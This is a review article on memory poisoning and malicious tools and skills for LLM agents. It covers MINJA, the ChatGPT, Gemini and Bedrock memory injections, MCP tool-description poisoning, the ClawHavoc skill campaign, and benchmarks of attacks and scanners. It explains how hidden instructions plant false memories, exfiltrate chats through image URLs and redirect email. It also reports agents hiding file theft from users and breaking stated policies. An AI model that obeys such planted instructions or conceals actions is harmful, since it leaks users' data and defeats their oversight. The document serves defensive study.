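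In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall. With an empty memory, their version of MINJA succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% against a small Llama model. When the memory started with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. But they tested only one pair of patients and one question, sent two attack queries each time, and used a retriever that compares spelling rather than meaning. Dong and colleagues had sent up to 15 attack queries per target, each followed by its shortened versions. The retest shows that testing with an empty memory overstates the attack's success, but it is too small to show how well existing records protect the user.

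Screening the queries worked well only when the defender knew what to look for. When Dong and colleagues told a model to flag this kind of substitution, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one set of health records but none in shopping. A model told to flag anything risky caught 53 of 135 in shopping, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the health records.

### ChatGPT: false facts, then a lasting leak

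Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, attacked ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced it. ChatGPT saves memories by calling a tool, and an indirect prompt injection can trigger that call, so he needed no access to the memory or the victim's account.

*ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024), a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker can alter ChatGPT's long-term memory through a Google document connected to the chat, an uploaded image or a web page. The document contained a list of false statements about the user, and ChatGPT saved each one as a separate memory, then used them in a new conversation. Rehberger could add dozens of memories at once or delete all the existing ones. The web page was less reliable. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything after browsing, and Rehberger got past this only a few times, by combining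 the request with another tool call or delaying it until a later message.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that the attack damages the integrity of the user's stored profile and every conversation that relies on it.

In June he sent OpenAI a more damaging version, which Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024) explains. This time a web page planted an instruction, rather than a fact, in ChatGPT's memory. The instruction made ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server and include the user's messages in the image's address. Loading the image, which could be invisible, sent the messages to the attacker. Because ChatGPT put its memories into each new conversation, the leak continued in all later chats.

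OpenAI had added a check for suspicious addresses to the web version in December 2023, but its macOS app launched without effective protection. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, which stopped the leak, but attackers could still use websites and documents to write memories.

OpenAI later gave browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes a way around this separation. A hostile comment on a website could make SearchGPT write instructions in its answer. ChatGPT followed those instructions when it read the answer, which let an attacker plant and extract memories. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote the advisory.

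### Gemini: waiting for the user to say yes

The next product attacked was Google's Gemini, in a February 2025 demonstration recorded in OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while handling untrusted content. Rehberger's attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), got around this by delaying the save until after Gemini had processed the hostile document.

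A user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini include a condition in the summary that it should save certain facts if the user replied with a common word such as "yes". The summary ended by asking whether the user wanted to know more. When the user agreed, Gemini treated the reply as permission and stored a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. It then gave the false age when asked how old the user was.

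Rehberger had reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low but did not rule out a fix. The likelihood rating is somewhat reasonable, since the victim had to upload a hostile document and continue the chat, and the interface showed a notice whenever Gemini saved a memory. The impact rating is harder to defend, because although a false age is harmless, the same method could store a false allergy or a false bank contact.

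### Amazon Bedrock Agents: a poisoned summary

In the ChatGPT and Gemini attacks, the injection had to get the assistant to use its memory tool. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could skip this step if the software saved a summary of every session. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes an attack on a travel assistant that the team built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents. Each user had a separate memory, so one user could not poison another's, unlike in MINJA.

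At the end of a session, Bedrock gives the conversation to a language model, which writes a summary for the memory. The conversation includes tool outputs, so an attacker who controls a web page the assistant reads also controls part of the summariser's input. In Unit 42's demonstration, the victim asked the assistant to read a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page used forged markers to make the attacker's words look like part of the summariser's instructions instead of part of the conversation.

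The assistant answered the question about parks normally, because the hidden text targeted the summariser. The summary included the attacker's instruction under an invented heading. Several days later the user came back to book a trip. Bedrock placed the stored summary in the assistant's system instructions, the part of the context that normally carries the developer's authority. The assistant made the booking and, without telling the user, used its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server.

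The instruction came from a stranger's web page but ended up among the developer's instructions. Developers can set Bedrock to keep such summaries for up to 365 days.

Amazon welcomed the research but said that developers could easily prevent the attack by turning on Bedrock's built-in protections, including a filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left the filter off. It agreed that the protections can stop the specific attack it demonstrated, but did not report how they perform against an attacker who adapts to them. Unit 42's post also recommends Palo Alto Networks' own security products, so neither company was neutral about how much protection Bedrock's users need.

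### Companies that plant recommendations

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, either against test agents or in their own demonstrations. Microsoft (2026) provided the first substantial evidence that others were using such attacks, in a February report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source, or to favour it in later conversations. The most aggressive included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft identified about 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, including one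 that sold security products. Ready-made code for such buttons was freely available, marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This attack is technically simpler than Rehberger's. The hostile text arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that distrusts tool outputs would not catch it. But the user has to click, and can read the hostile text by looking at the filled-in request.

Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate, but says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of a poisoned assistant giving bad financial or medical advice are hypothetical, and it documents no victim. Microsoft's search may also have missed subtler attempts, since every request it found contained an explicit instruction to remember something.

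Even so, the report strengthens Rehberger's side of the argument with OpenAI. OpenAI's 2024 fix blocked the route by which stolen messages left the app, but a company that wants its product recommended doesn't need to steal messages. It benefits from the false memory alone, which OpenAI had declined to treat as a security vulnerability.

### How long does a planted entry last?

For a planted entry to do harm in a later session, the software has to write it, the entry has to survive until then, the agent has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. If $w$, $s$, $r$ and $a$ are the probabilities of these four events, each given the ones before it, the chance of harm from that entry is

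$$P = w \cdot s \cdot r \cdot a$$

Chen and colleagues placed the entries in the memory themselves, which set $w$ and $s$ to 1, and measured the rest. Dong and colleagues showed that $w$ can be close to 1 for a user who shares the memory. They mixed harmless queries with the attack but did not test a memory that deletes or rewrites its records. The product demonstrations showed that all four events can happen, but not how often.

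That left $s$ almost unknown. If an entry survives each ordinary session with probability 0.99, it has a 61% chance of still being there after 50 sessions. If the probability is 0.9, the chance is about 0.5%. A test in the session right after planting can hardly distinguish the two cases, even though the compromise is lasting in the first and over within weeks in the second.

$r$ depends on the design of the memory. ChatGPT and Bedrock automatically put stored material into new sessions, so a planted entry did not have to match the user's request. In the agents that Chen and colleagues and Dong and colleagues attacked, a planted entry had to be retrieved from among genuine records. Nobody had run the same attack on several designs, so the published rates could not show which design was safest.

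*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticised AgentPoison and MINJA for assuming attackers had unrealistic access, and tested poisoning through incoming messages such as email. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that planted entries could still work after 100 harmless sessions. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that five memory systems differed widely in how vulnerable they were, but none was immune.

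## 2025 to 2026: tools and skills written by strangers

A false entry in memory does harm only if the software saves it, it survives, and the agent later retrieves and follows it. An attacker can skip most of these steps by getting a user to install a malicious tool or skill. It then stays installed until someone removes it, and the agent consults it whenever it seems to fit the task.

An installed component also has an authority that a web page lacks. Many defences mark the page as data or train the model to ignore commands in it, but a skill consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking whether a skill contains instructions is useless, because the defender has to work out whether any of them are bad. Some stricter defences settle the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent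 reads anything else. These also fit skills poorly, because a skill is supposed to supply part of the plan.

Unit 42 notes that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a hostile skill can act through every account the agent is logged in to.

### Hostile tool descriptions

Tools came under attack before skills did. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described an attack in which someone publishes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool whose description contains instructions for the model. The model receives the whole description, while most interfaces show the user only a name or a short version.

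The security company's researchers built a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a piece of text. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to put two of the user's private files in the text field and to hide this from the user by explaining the arithmetic at length. They connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent, which sent both files. One file typically holds passwords for other services, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the key, even when expanded.

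In a second experiment, the attack worked without the agent calling the hostile tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and to a hostile server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description included a false claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked for an email to someone else, Cursor sent it to the attacker. Both tools' descriptions were in the same context, and the model applied what it read in the adding tool's description to the email tool. Only the trusted email tool had run, so a user checking the log would have had to notice the wrong address to detect the attack.

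A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. An attacker can offer a useful, harmless tool for months, then add a malicious instruction to its description once enough people have installed it.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning. When the user approves a tool's description, the client stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and refuses any later description with a different hash. This stops rug pulls, but it doesn't protect against descriptions that were malicious from the start or the kind of forged tool feedback that Zheng and colleagues tested.

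The notification gives no success rates, and Invariant Labs sold products to defend against such attacks. But the weakness affects any client, not just Cursor, that passes on tool descriptions without checking them or showing them in full.

### Why skills are hard to check

Skills in the format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 load in stages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) matches each stage to a kind of attack. An attacker can misrepresent what the skill is and what permissions it needs in the description, inject instructions through the main file, and run harmful code through the scripts.

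Attackers can also split an attack between prose and code. For example, the main file might tell the agent to download a settings file, and a script in the folder might then load the settings and run a command they contain. The instruction looks like a normal set-up step, and the script like a normal settings loader. A malware scanner examines the script and a prompt injection filter examines the text, so both can miss an attack that requires the agent to follow the instruction and then run the script.

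Real attackers combine malicious code with prompt injection. In a study for the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) examined skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The injected text leads the agent to accept code that a person would probably reject, and the code does things that text alone cannot.

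Some skills fetch instructions or code from a web address each time they run, so part of an attack may be outside the skill's folder, and whoever controls the address can change the skill after a reviewer has approved it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found this in 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, and in 21% of the malicious ones. Non-malicious skills do this too, including one for Moltbook, a site with 1.5 million users. It ran every few hours without supervision and replaced its own instructions whenever the site published a new version. Moltbook's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, could have used the skill to send commands to all of those users' agents.

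### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the official marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there with practically no review.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, reconstructs the first large attack. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Koi Security exposed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. By 5 February Antiy had found 1,184 malicious packages in the marketplace's history. They came from 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them.

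Most of the skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers. Their documentation was 500 to 700 lines long and probably written by AI. A prerequisites section listed a helper program as a requirement. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners could not open. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal. The command installed a program that steals browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

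This was fairly conventional malware distributed in a new way. Antiy stresses that the documents deceived people into installing the helper themselves, although an agent following the same instructions might also have installed it. Other skills did the harm directly. One fetched the weather as described but also stole the file where OpenClaw keeps the user's keys for paid AI services.

ClawHub's operators removed most of the skills and added a reporting feature that hides any skill three users report. When Antiy published its report, 60 malicious packages with 14,285 downloads in total were still available. The number of victims is unclear, because a download doesn't always lead to an infection and, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, attackers can inflate download counts.

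A few skills attacked the agent itself. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including deleted ones recovered from its history. Of the 703, 12 tried to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. Another skill's set-up script altered the agent's settings so that every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder would not undo that change.

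### Why the counts differ

Published figures for the share of bad skills range from 0.2% to more than a third. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills in early February and Koi Security audited 2,857, while Liu and colleagues surveyed several marketplaces in two separate studies. They counted different things:

| Counted by | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Skills confirmed malicious by their behaviour (157 of 98,380) | 0.2% |
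| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills confirmed malicious by hand (76 of 3,984) | 1.9% |
| Koi Security | Malicious skills (341 of 2,857) | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with a critical warning from an automated scan (534 of 3,984) | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with a warning of any severity (1,467 of 3,984) | 36.8% |

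The two largest figures mostly count skills that were written carelessly. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, distinguishes these from skills that are meant to do harm. A developer who leaves a password in a script has published a vulnerable skill but isn't an attacker. Snyk (2026) blurred this difference by claiming 1,467 malicious payloads in its headline, although that is the number of skills with any warning.

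The counts of 76 and 1,184 are harder to reconcile, since both cover ClawHub in the same week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say their count of 76 is incomplete because they didn't have time to check every skill their scanner flagged. They also counted each skill once, however many versions it had, while Antiy counted packages across the whole upload history, including deleted ones. Two researchers checked by hand each of the 703 skills in the collection by Guo and colleagues, so the true number of malicious skills was far above 76, and Antiy's figure is plausible as a count of packages.

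The often repeated claim that 20% of ClawHub was malicious is unreliable. *SkillLite* (2026) pairs that share with a Cisco count of over 800 skills, and *SkillGate* (2026) pairs it with a count of 1,184, so the two cannot refer to the same total. The share also depended heavily on when it was measured. *SkillSieve* (2026) reports that 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi Security found came from ClawHavoc, so one group's uploads could multiply the rate within days.

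Liu and colleagues' 0.2% is so low partly because they searched a much larger pool and set a stricter standard. *SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues' search flagged 4,287 suspicious skills, of which 157 were confirmed as malicious.

### Skill-Inject

Schmotz and colleagues tested whether the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would obey hostile instructions hidden in skills. They inserted 71 instructions into 23 skills. Thirty were obviously harmful, such as deleting all files or encrypting them and sending the password to an attacker. The other 41 were context-dependent, meaning that the same action could be legitimate in one organisation and data theft in another. The researchers paired these injections with realistic tasks to produce 202 test cases.

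For the obvious injections they measured how often a single attempt succeeded. They also took a smaller set of injections, tried each at five positions in the file, and counted how many succeeded at least once:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
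| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, was the most resistant. Against Opus 4.5, 15.9% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 0.5% in Gray Swan's public competition and 4.7% in its test of strong attacks. The tasks differed, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but a higher rate for skills makes sense if models treat a skill as more authoritative than a web page.

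Hiding the harmful part in a script made attacks more effective. Obvious injections succeeded 62.8% of the time through a script and 53.7% as plain text, while context-dependent injections succeeded 71.8% and 53.8% of the time, respectively. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it.

The context-dependent injections are harder to score. In one example, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to upload a backup to a central server after every change. The agent should comply if the user's company runs the server, but if an attacker runs it, every document leaks. The skill's text is identical in both cases, so the text alone doesn't show whether the agent should comply.

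With no further information, agents carried out between 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these instructions. Schmotz and colleagues concede that this isn't clearly a failure, since an agent that refuses every unfamiliar step would be useless. So they added a policy to the agent's standing instructions that either prohibited the action or authorised it. In a further test, the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description. The averages for three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and a small GPT-5.1 model) were:

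| Policy | Injection in the main file | Injection in the description too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action prohibited | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

A clear prohibition helped, but agents still broke it about a quarter of the time. One extra sentence in the skill's description cancelled most of the benefit. The description influences the agent before it opens the skill, and the agent also uses it to choose between skills, so an attacker has good reason to target it.

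Authorisation also failed to work as intended, because agents were on average slightly less likely to perform an approved action than one that no policy mentioned. Schmotz and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked language models to screen skills before installation. The models recommended 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most injected ones, but many still rejected an injected action after a policy had approved it. Their decisions depended too much on how suspicious the text looked and too little on whether the action was allowed.

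These attacks were simple, and a determined attacker would do better. Mecca and colleagues cite *SkillJect*, an automated system that rewrites a skill repeatedly until the attack works. It succeeded 34% to 57% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any in the tables above.

### Honest skills with holes

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch content written by third parties, such as forum posts. Anyone who can write such a post can try to inject instructions through an otherwise harmless skill, without publishing a skill themselves.

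Mecca and colleagues tested this on models from mid-2026. They scanned 954 popular skills from another catalogue, skills.sh, and their tool flagged 17.6% of them. Reviewers confirmed 84 of 100 sampled findings as real weaknesses, none of them deliberate. The researchers then attacked five of the flawed skills through material the skills were designed to process, such as web pages and proposed code changes. Each of six models ran each skill once. None of the five attacks worked against Claude Sonnet 5, one each worked against GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, three against DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four each against Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

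Thirty runs are too few to rank the models. In the transcripts for two of the skills, every model described the hostile material as risky, but some ran it anyway, so recognising an attack does not guarantee that a model will stop.

### How well do scanners work?

By mid-2026 at least nine tools could scan skills for malicious content. Guo and colleagues compared them on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They took the harmless skills from ClawHub's most downloaded. Because the malicious skills found on ClawHub were so alike, they had a language model generate 3,214 more, covering 108 combinations of attack method, harm and hiding place. They had an agent load each generated skill in an isolated environment and kept the skill only if they saw signs of the intended attack.

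| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a language model catch far more attacks, but they also raise many more false alarms, because installing a helper program or asking for a password can be part of a theft in one skill and a normal step in another. Most tools caught fewer of the attacks written entirely in prose. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 99.1% of those split between code and prose, but only 74.8% of those purely in prose. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the pure prose attacks.

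The ranking looks quite different on the 703 real skills alone. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them because most delivered malware, often of a kind that antivirus programs recognise. It caught only 9.1% of those that stole passwords or keys. These results are a fair guide to protection against the attackers of early 2026, but the full benchmark is a better guide to what happens once attackers change their methods.

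Tools built for other purposes did badly at detecting malicious skills. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for malicious software packages and six defences against prompt injection. The tools that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless ones, and one flagged every skill in the benchmark. Combining a tool for code with a tool for prose didn't solve this, because their combined alarms don't show how the prose and the code relate.

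The false alarms matter because most skills are harmless. If a share $b$ of skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share $t$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

If 2% of skills are malicious ($b = 2\%$), which is close to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' confirmed rate, Sentry's scanner would find 984 of the 1,000 malicious skills in a marketplace of 50,000 and raise about 11,500 false alarms. About 8% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. For VirusTotal that share would be about 80%, but it would miss almost 800 malicious skills.

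### Skills from unfamiliar sources

A scanner can also do well on a test by learning the habits of the people who built the test set. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this by combining public collections into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They trained simple classifiers that judge a skill by the words in its main file, and scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

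The best classifier scored 0.932 when the skills were split at random into training and test sets. It scored 0.916 when malicious skills with similar structures were also kept in the same set, so that no test attack closely resembled a training one. But the score fell to 0.665 when the test skills came from collections the classifier had never seen. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice.

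Three ready-made scanners did no better on the same skills. Two flagged about 1% of harmless skills but caught no more than 2.5% of malicious ones. The third caught 25.3% of malicious skills but flagged half of the harmless ones. All three ran without a language model and checked only the main text, so a full scan could achieve better results.

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traced the false alarms to two collections. One contains descriptions of security tools, which naturally mention attacks. The other comes from a template whose harmless and malicious versions differ only in their commands, such as checking disk space in one and deleting files in the other. The paper's own detector, a small language model trained for the task, flagged all 90 harmless versions. GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none, but it caught only 42.8% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar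 sources.

The drop might be smaller in a real marketplace, since the harmless test skills come almost entirely from these two unusual collections. Even so, a detector trained on one marketplace may perform worse on another. When Huang and colleagues set their detector to catch 99% of malicious skills, it flagged 22.6% of harmless skills from familiar sources and 50.5% from unfamiliar ones.

Mecca and colleagues report the best detection rate so far. Their tool has Claude Sonnet 5 read the whole skill and assess its purpose, and it found all 345 planted injections. But they had chosen Sonnet 5 based on its performance on 165 of those cases, and they built the other 180 from skills the tool had already passed as clean. The tool also flagged 45 of 130 supposedly harmless skills, and reviewers agreed with most of its findings. Whether those flags were false alarms depends on whether the user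 wants to block only attackers or careless authors as well.

### Signing, review and limited permissions

A digital signature lets a client check who published a package and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing skills would make it harder to impersonate a known developer or tamper with a skill on its way to the user. But the ClawHavoc accounts published under their own names and could have signed their malware too. Signatures help most when an identity is hard to replace, and a week-old GitHub account is easy to replace. A signature on the folder also doesn't cover instructions that the skill fetches later, and a skill that an agent wrote for itself has no outside publisher to sign it.

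Manual review can catch problems that checking a signature misses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that marketplaces block every skill with a critical warning until a person has checked it. They found such warnings in 13.4% of skills. At that rate, the 500 submissions that large platforms were receiving each day would require about 67 manual checks. This seems manageable for a large marketplace, and would have stopped much of ClawHavoc. It wouldn't stop a skill that changes after approval, and a reviewer often cannot know whether a backup server belongs to the user's company.

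Fixing a flawed skill is also harder than finding the flaw. When Mecca and colleagues patched their five skills and repeated the 30 runs, successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. In two of those three, the patch had put a warning in the troubleshooting section, which the agent never reached. In the third, the model did not follow a new instruction to ask the user first.

Limiting an agent's permissions can stop an attack that the model doesn't notice. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill as untrusted, giving it only the access its task requires, and requiring authorisation for actions that affect the outside world. An agent that has no network access while it edits a presentation cannot upload the file, even if it tries to follow a skill's instruction to do so. But many useful skills need both private data and a network connection. One of Mecca and colleagues' five skills leaked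 a login credential to a third party as part of its normal operation, and five of the six models allowed this.

Limits on a single component are also easy to get around if its text can influence the rest of the agent. Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers didn't need permission to send email, because its description redirected another tool that had that permission. The limits therefore have to apply to the whole session and account for which text influenced each action.

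## 2026: following poisoned memories from writing to use

AgentPoison and MINJA measured parts of the route from a poisoned memory to a harmful action, and the attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock showed that text from a hostile web page or document could enter memory and later lead to such an action. In 2026 researchers began to measure the stages separately: whether the agent writes the hostile content to memory, whether it retrieves that content in a later session, and whether it then acts on it.

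### Why the stages multiply

Suppose attackers expose 1,000 copies each of assistants A and B to the same false preference. Assistant A saves almost everything, so 950 copies store the preference. But A rarely searches its memory, so only 95 copies retrieve it for a later request, and 19 act on it. Assistant B is more selective, and only 300 copies store the preference. But B loads its whole memory into every session, so all 300 retrieve it, and 150 act on it.

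A stores the false preference more than three times as often as B, but B does harm almost eight times as often. For A the calculation is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1.9%, and for B it is 0.30 × 1 × 0.50 = 15%.

This is the earlier formula $w \cdot s \cdot r \cdot a$ with survival and retrieval combined. Each rate is a share of the cases that got through the previous stage. The 19 harmful copies of A are 20% of those that retrieved the entry but 1.9% of the total, and multiplying the 1.9% by the other rates would count the earlier failures twice. This mistake is easy to make with published figures because benchmarks use "retrieval success" for different things.

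### Six ways to get an entry written

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. In the first session, the agent does a routine task with material that contains hostile content, and a language model then checks whether the attacker's instruction is in the agent's memory. In the second session, a related request tests whether the agent follows that instruction. Dash and colleagues call the share of attacker instructions written to memory "attack success". Their "retrieval success" is the share of written entries that later influenced the agent, so it covers both retrieval and use.

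The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research that also writes its own skills:

| Attack | How it works | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: written | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | Asks for a save once the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
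| Repetition | Repeats a claim so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible fact | States a falsehood that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Imitates a record of a successful past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill insertion | Adds a hostile step to a task that the agent turns into a skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Averaged over the two agents, 50.46% of attacks produced a memory entry and 41.05% of those entries led to the intended behaviour, but the agents differed widely. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and then averaging gives a success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the agent acted on a much smaller share of them, so the two attacks had similar success rates, at 9% and 8%.

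Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from the software and instructions around the model. Hermes has a broader policy than OpenClaw on what to save and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that help an agent with long projects also make it easier to poison.

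Other models might behave differently. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the hostile text also arrived in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of through a real tool call. The label may have made the agents more careful than they would be in practice.

### Why injection filters miss these attacks

The first three attacks in the table contain visible signs, such as a command to remember something or a suspicious amount of repetition, but the other three do not. For example, a document might describe entering a password on an attacker's website as normal office procedure, and an agent whose policy is to save useful facts would save that claim.

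Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection defences on both kinds of attack. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to screen the input. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with visible traces and 42.5% of the less visible ones, with false alarms on only 1% of harmless material. Retraining a smaller detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for the less visible attacks from 18.3% to 46.7%, but it caught slightly fewer of the visible ones and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

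Better training may not solve this, because a false statement about office procedure can look exactly like a true one. The researchers therefore recommend checking each entry when the agent writes it, against a narrow policy on what the agent may store and a record of where the content came from. Work on origin labels develops the idea of recording origins further.

### Memories that wait for the right question

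In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used models as assistants with long-term memory. Their attack, sleeper memory poisoning, plants a false memory about the user, which has no effect until a relevant request comes up. They paired ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were meant to change what the assistant said, such as which brand it favoured, and 200 to change what an agent did, such as where it uploaded files.

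The attacker didn't write a new injection for each document. One model proposed a reusable template and another explained why it had failed, until the template worked with many different memories. The first and third columns below show how often an assistant with a memory tool saved the false memory. The others show how often the model acted on it in a later session, given a related request and the memory in its context:

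| Model | Conversation: written | Conversation: acted on | Agent action: written | Agent action: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every conversational memory but acted on only about half of those it later saw. For agent actions, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a harmful memory but followed 60% of those already there, so a model that rarely saves harmful memories may still follow them.

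Retrieval depended mainly on whether the request was related to the false memory. A separate model that selected relevant memories picked the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Across all three stages combined, the researchers report success rates for related requests of 41.0% to 73.9% in conversation and 3.0% to 66.0% in agent actions. The rate for unrelated requests was no more than 5%.

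Prompt-based defences worked unevenly. An automatically refined warning in the standing instructions cut the write rate for conversational memories from 99.8% to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When the attacker adapted the template to the warning, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%.

### Improving one stage can spoil another

For GPT-5.4 and agent actions, the separate rates multiply to 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83 = 79%, yet the highest combined rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model is 66%. They measured writing separately from the later stages so that every model had the same sample size. Multiplying the averages assumes that the memories a model saves are as likely to be retrieved and used as the rest, which may be false.

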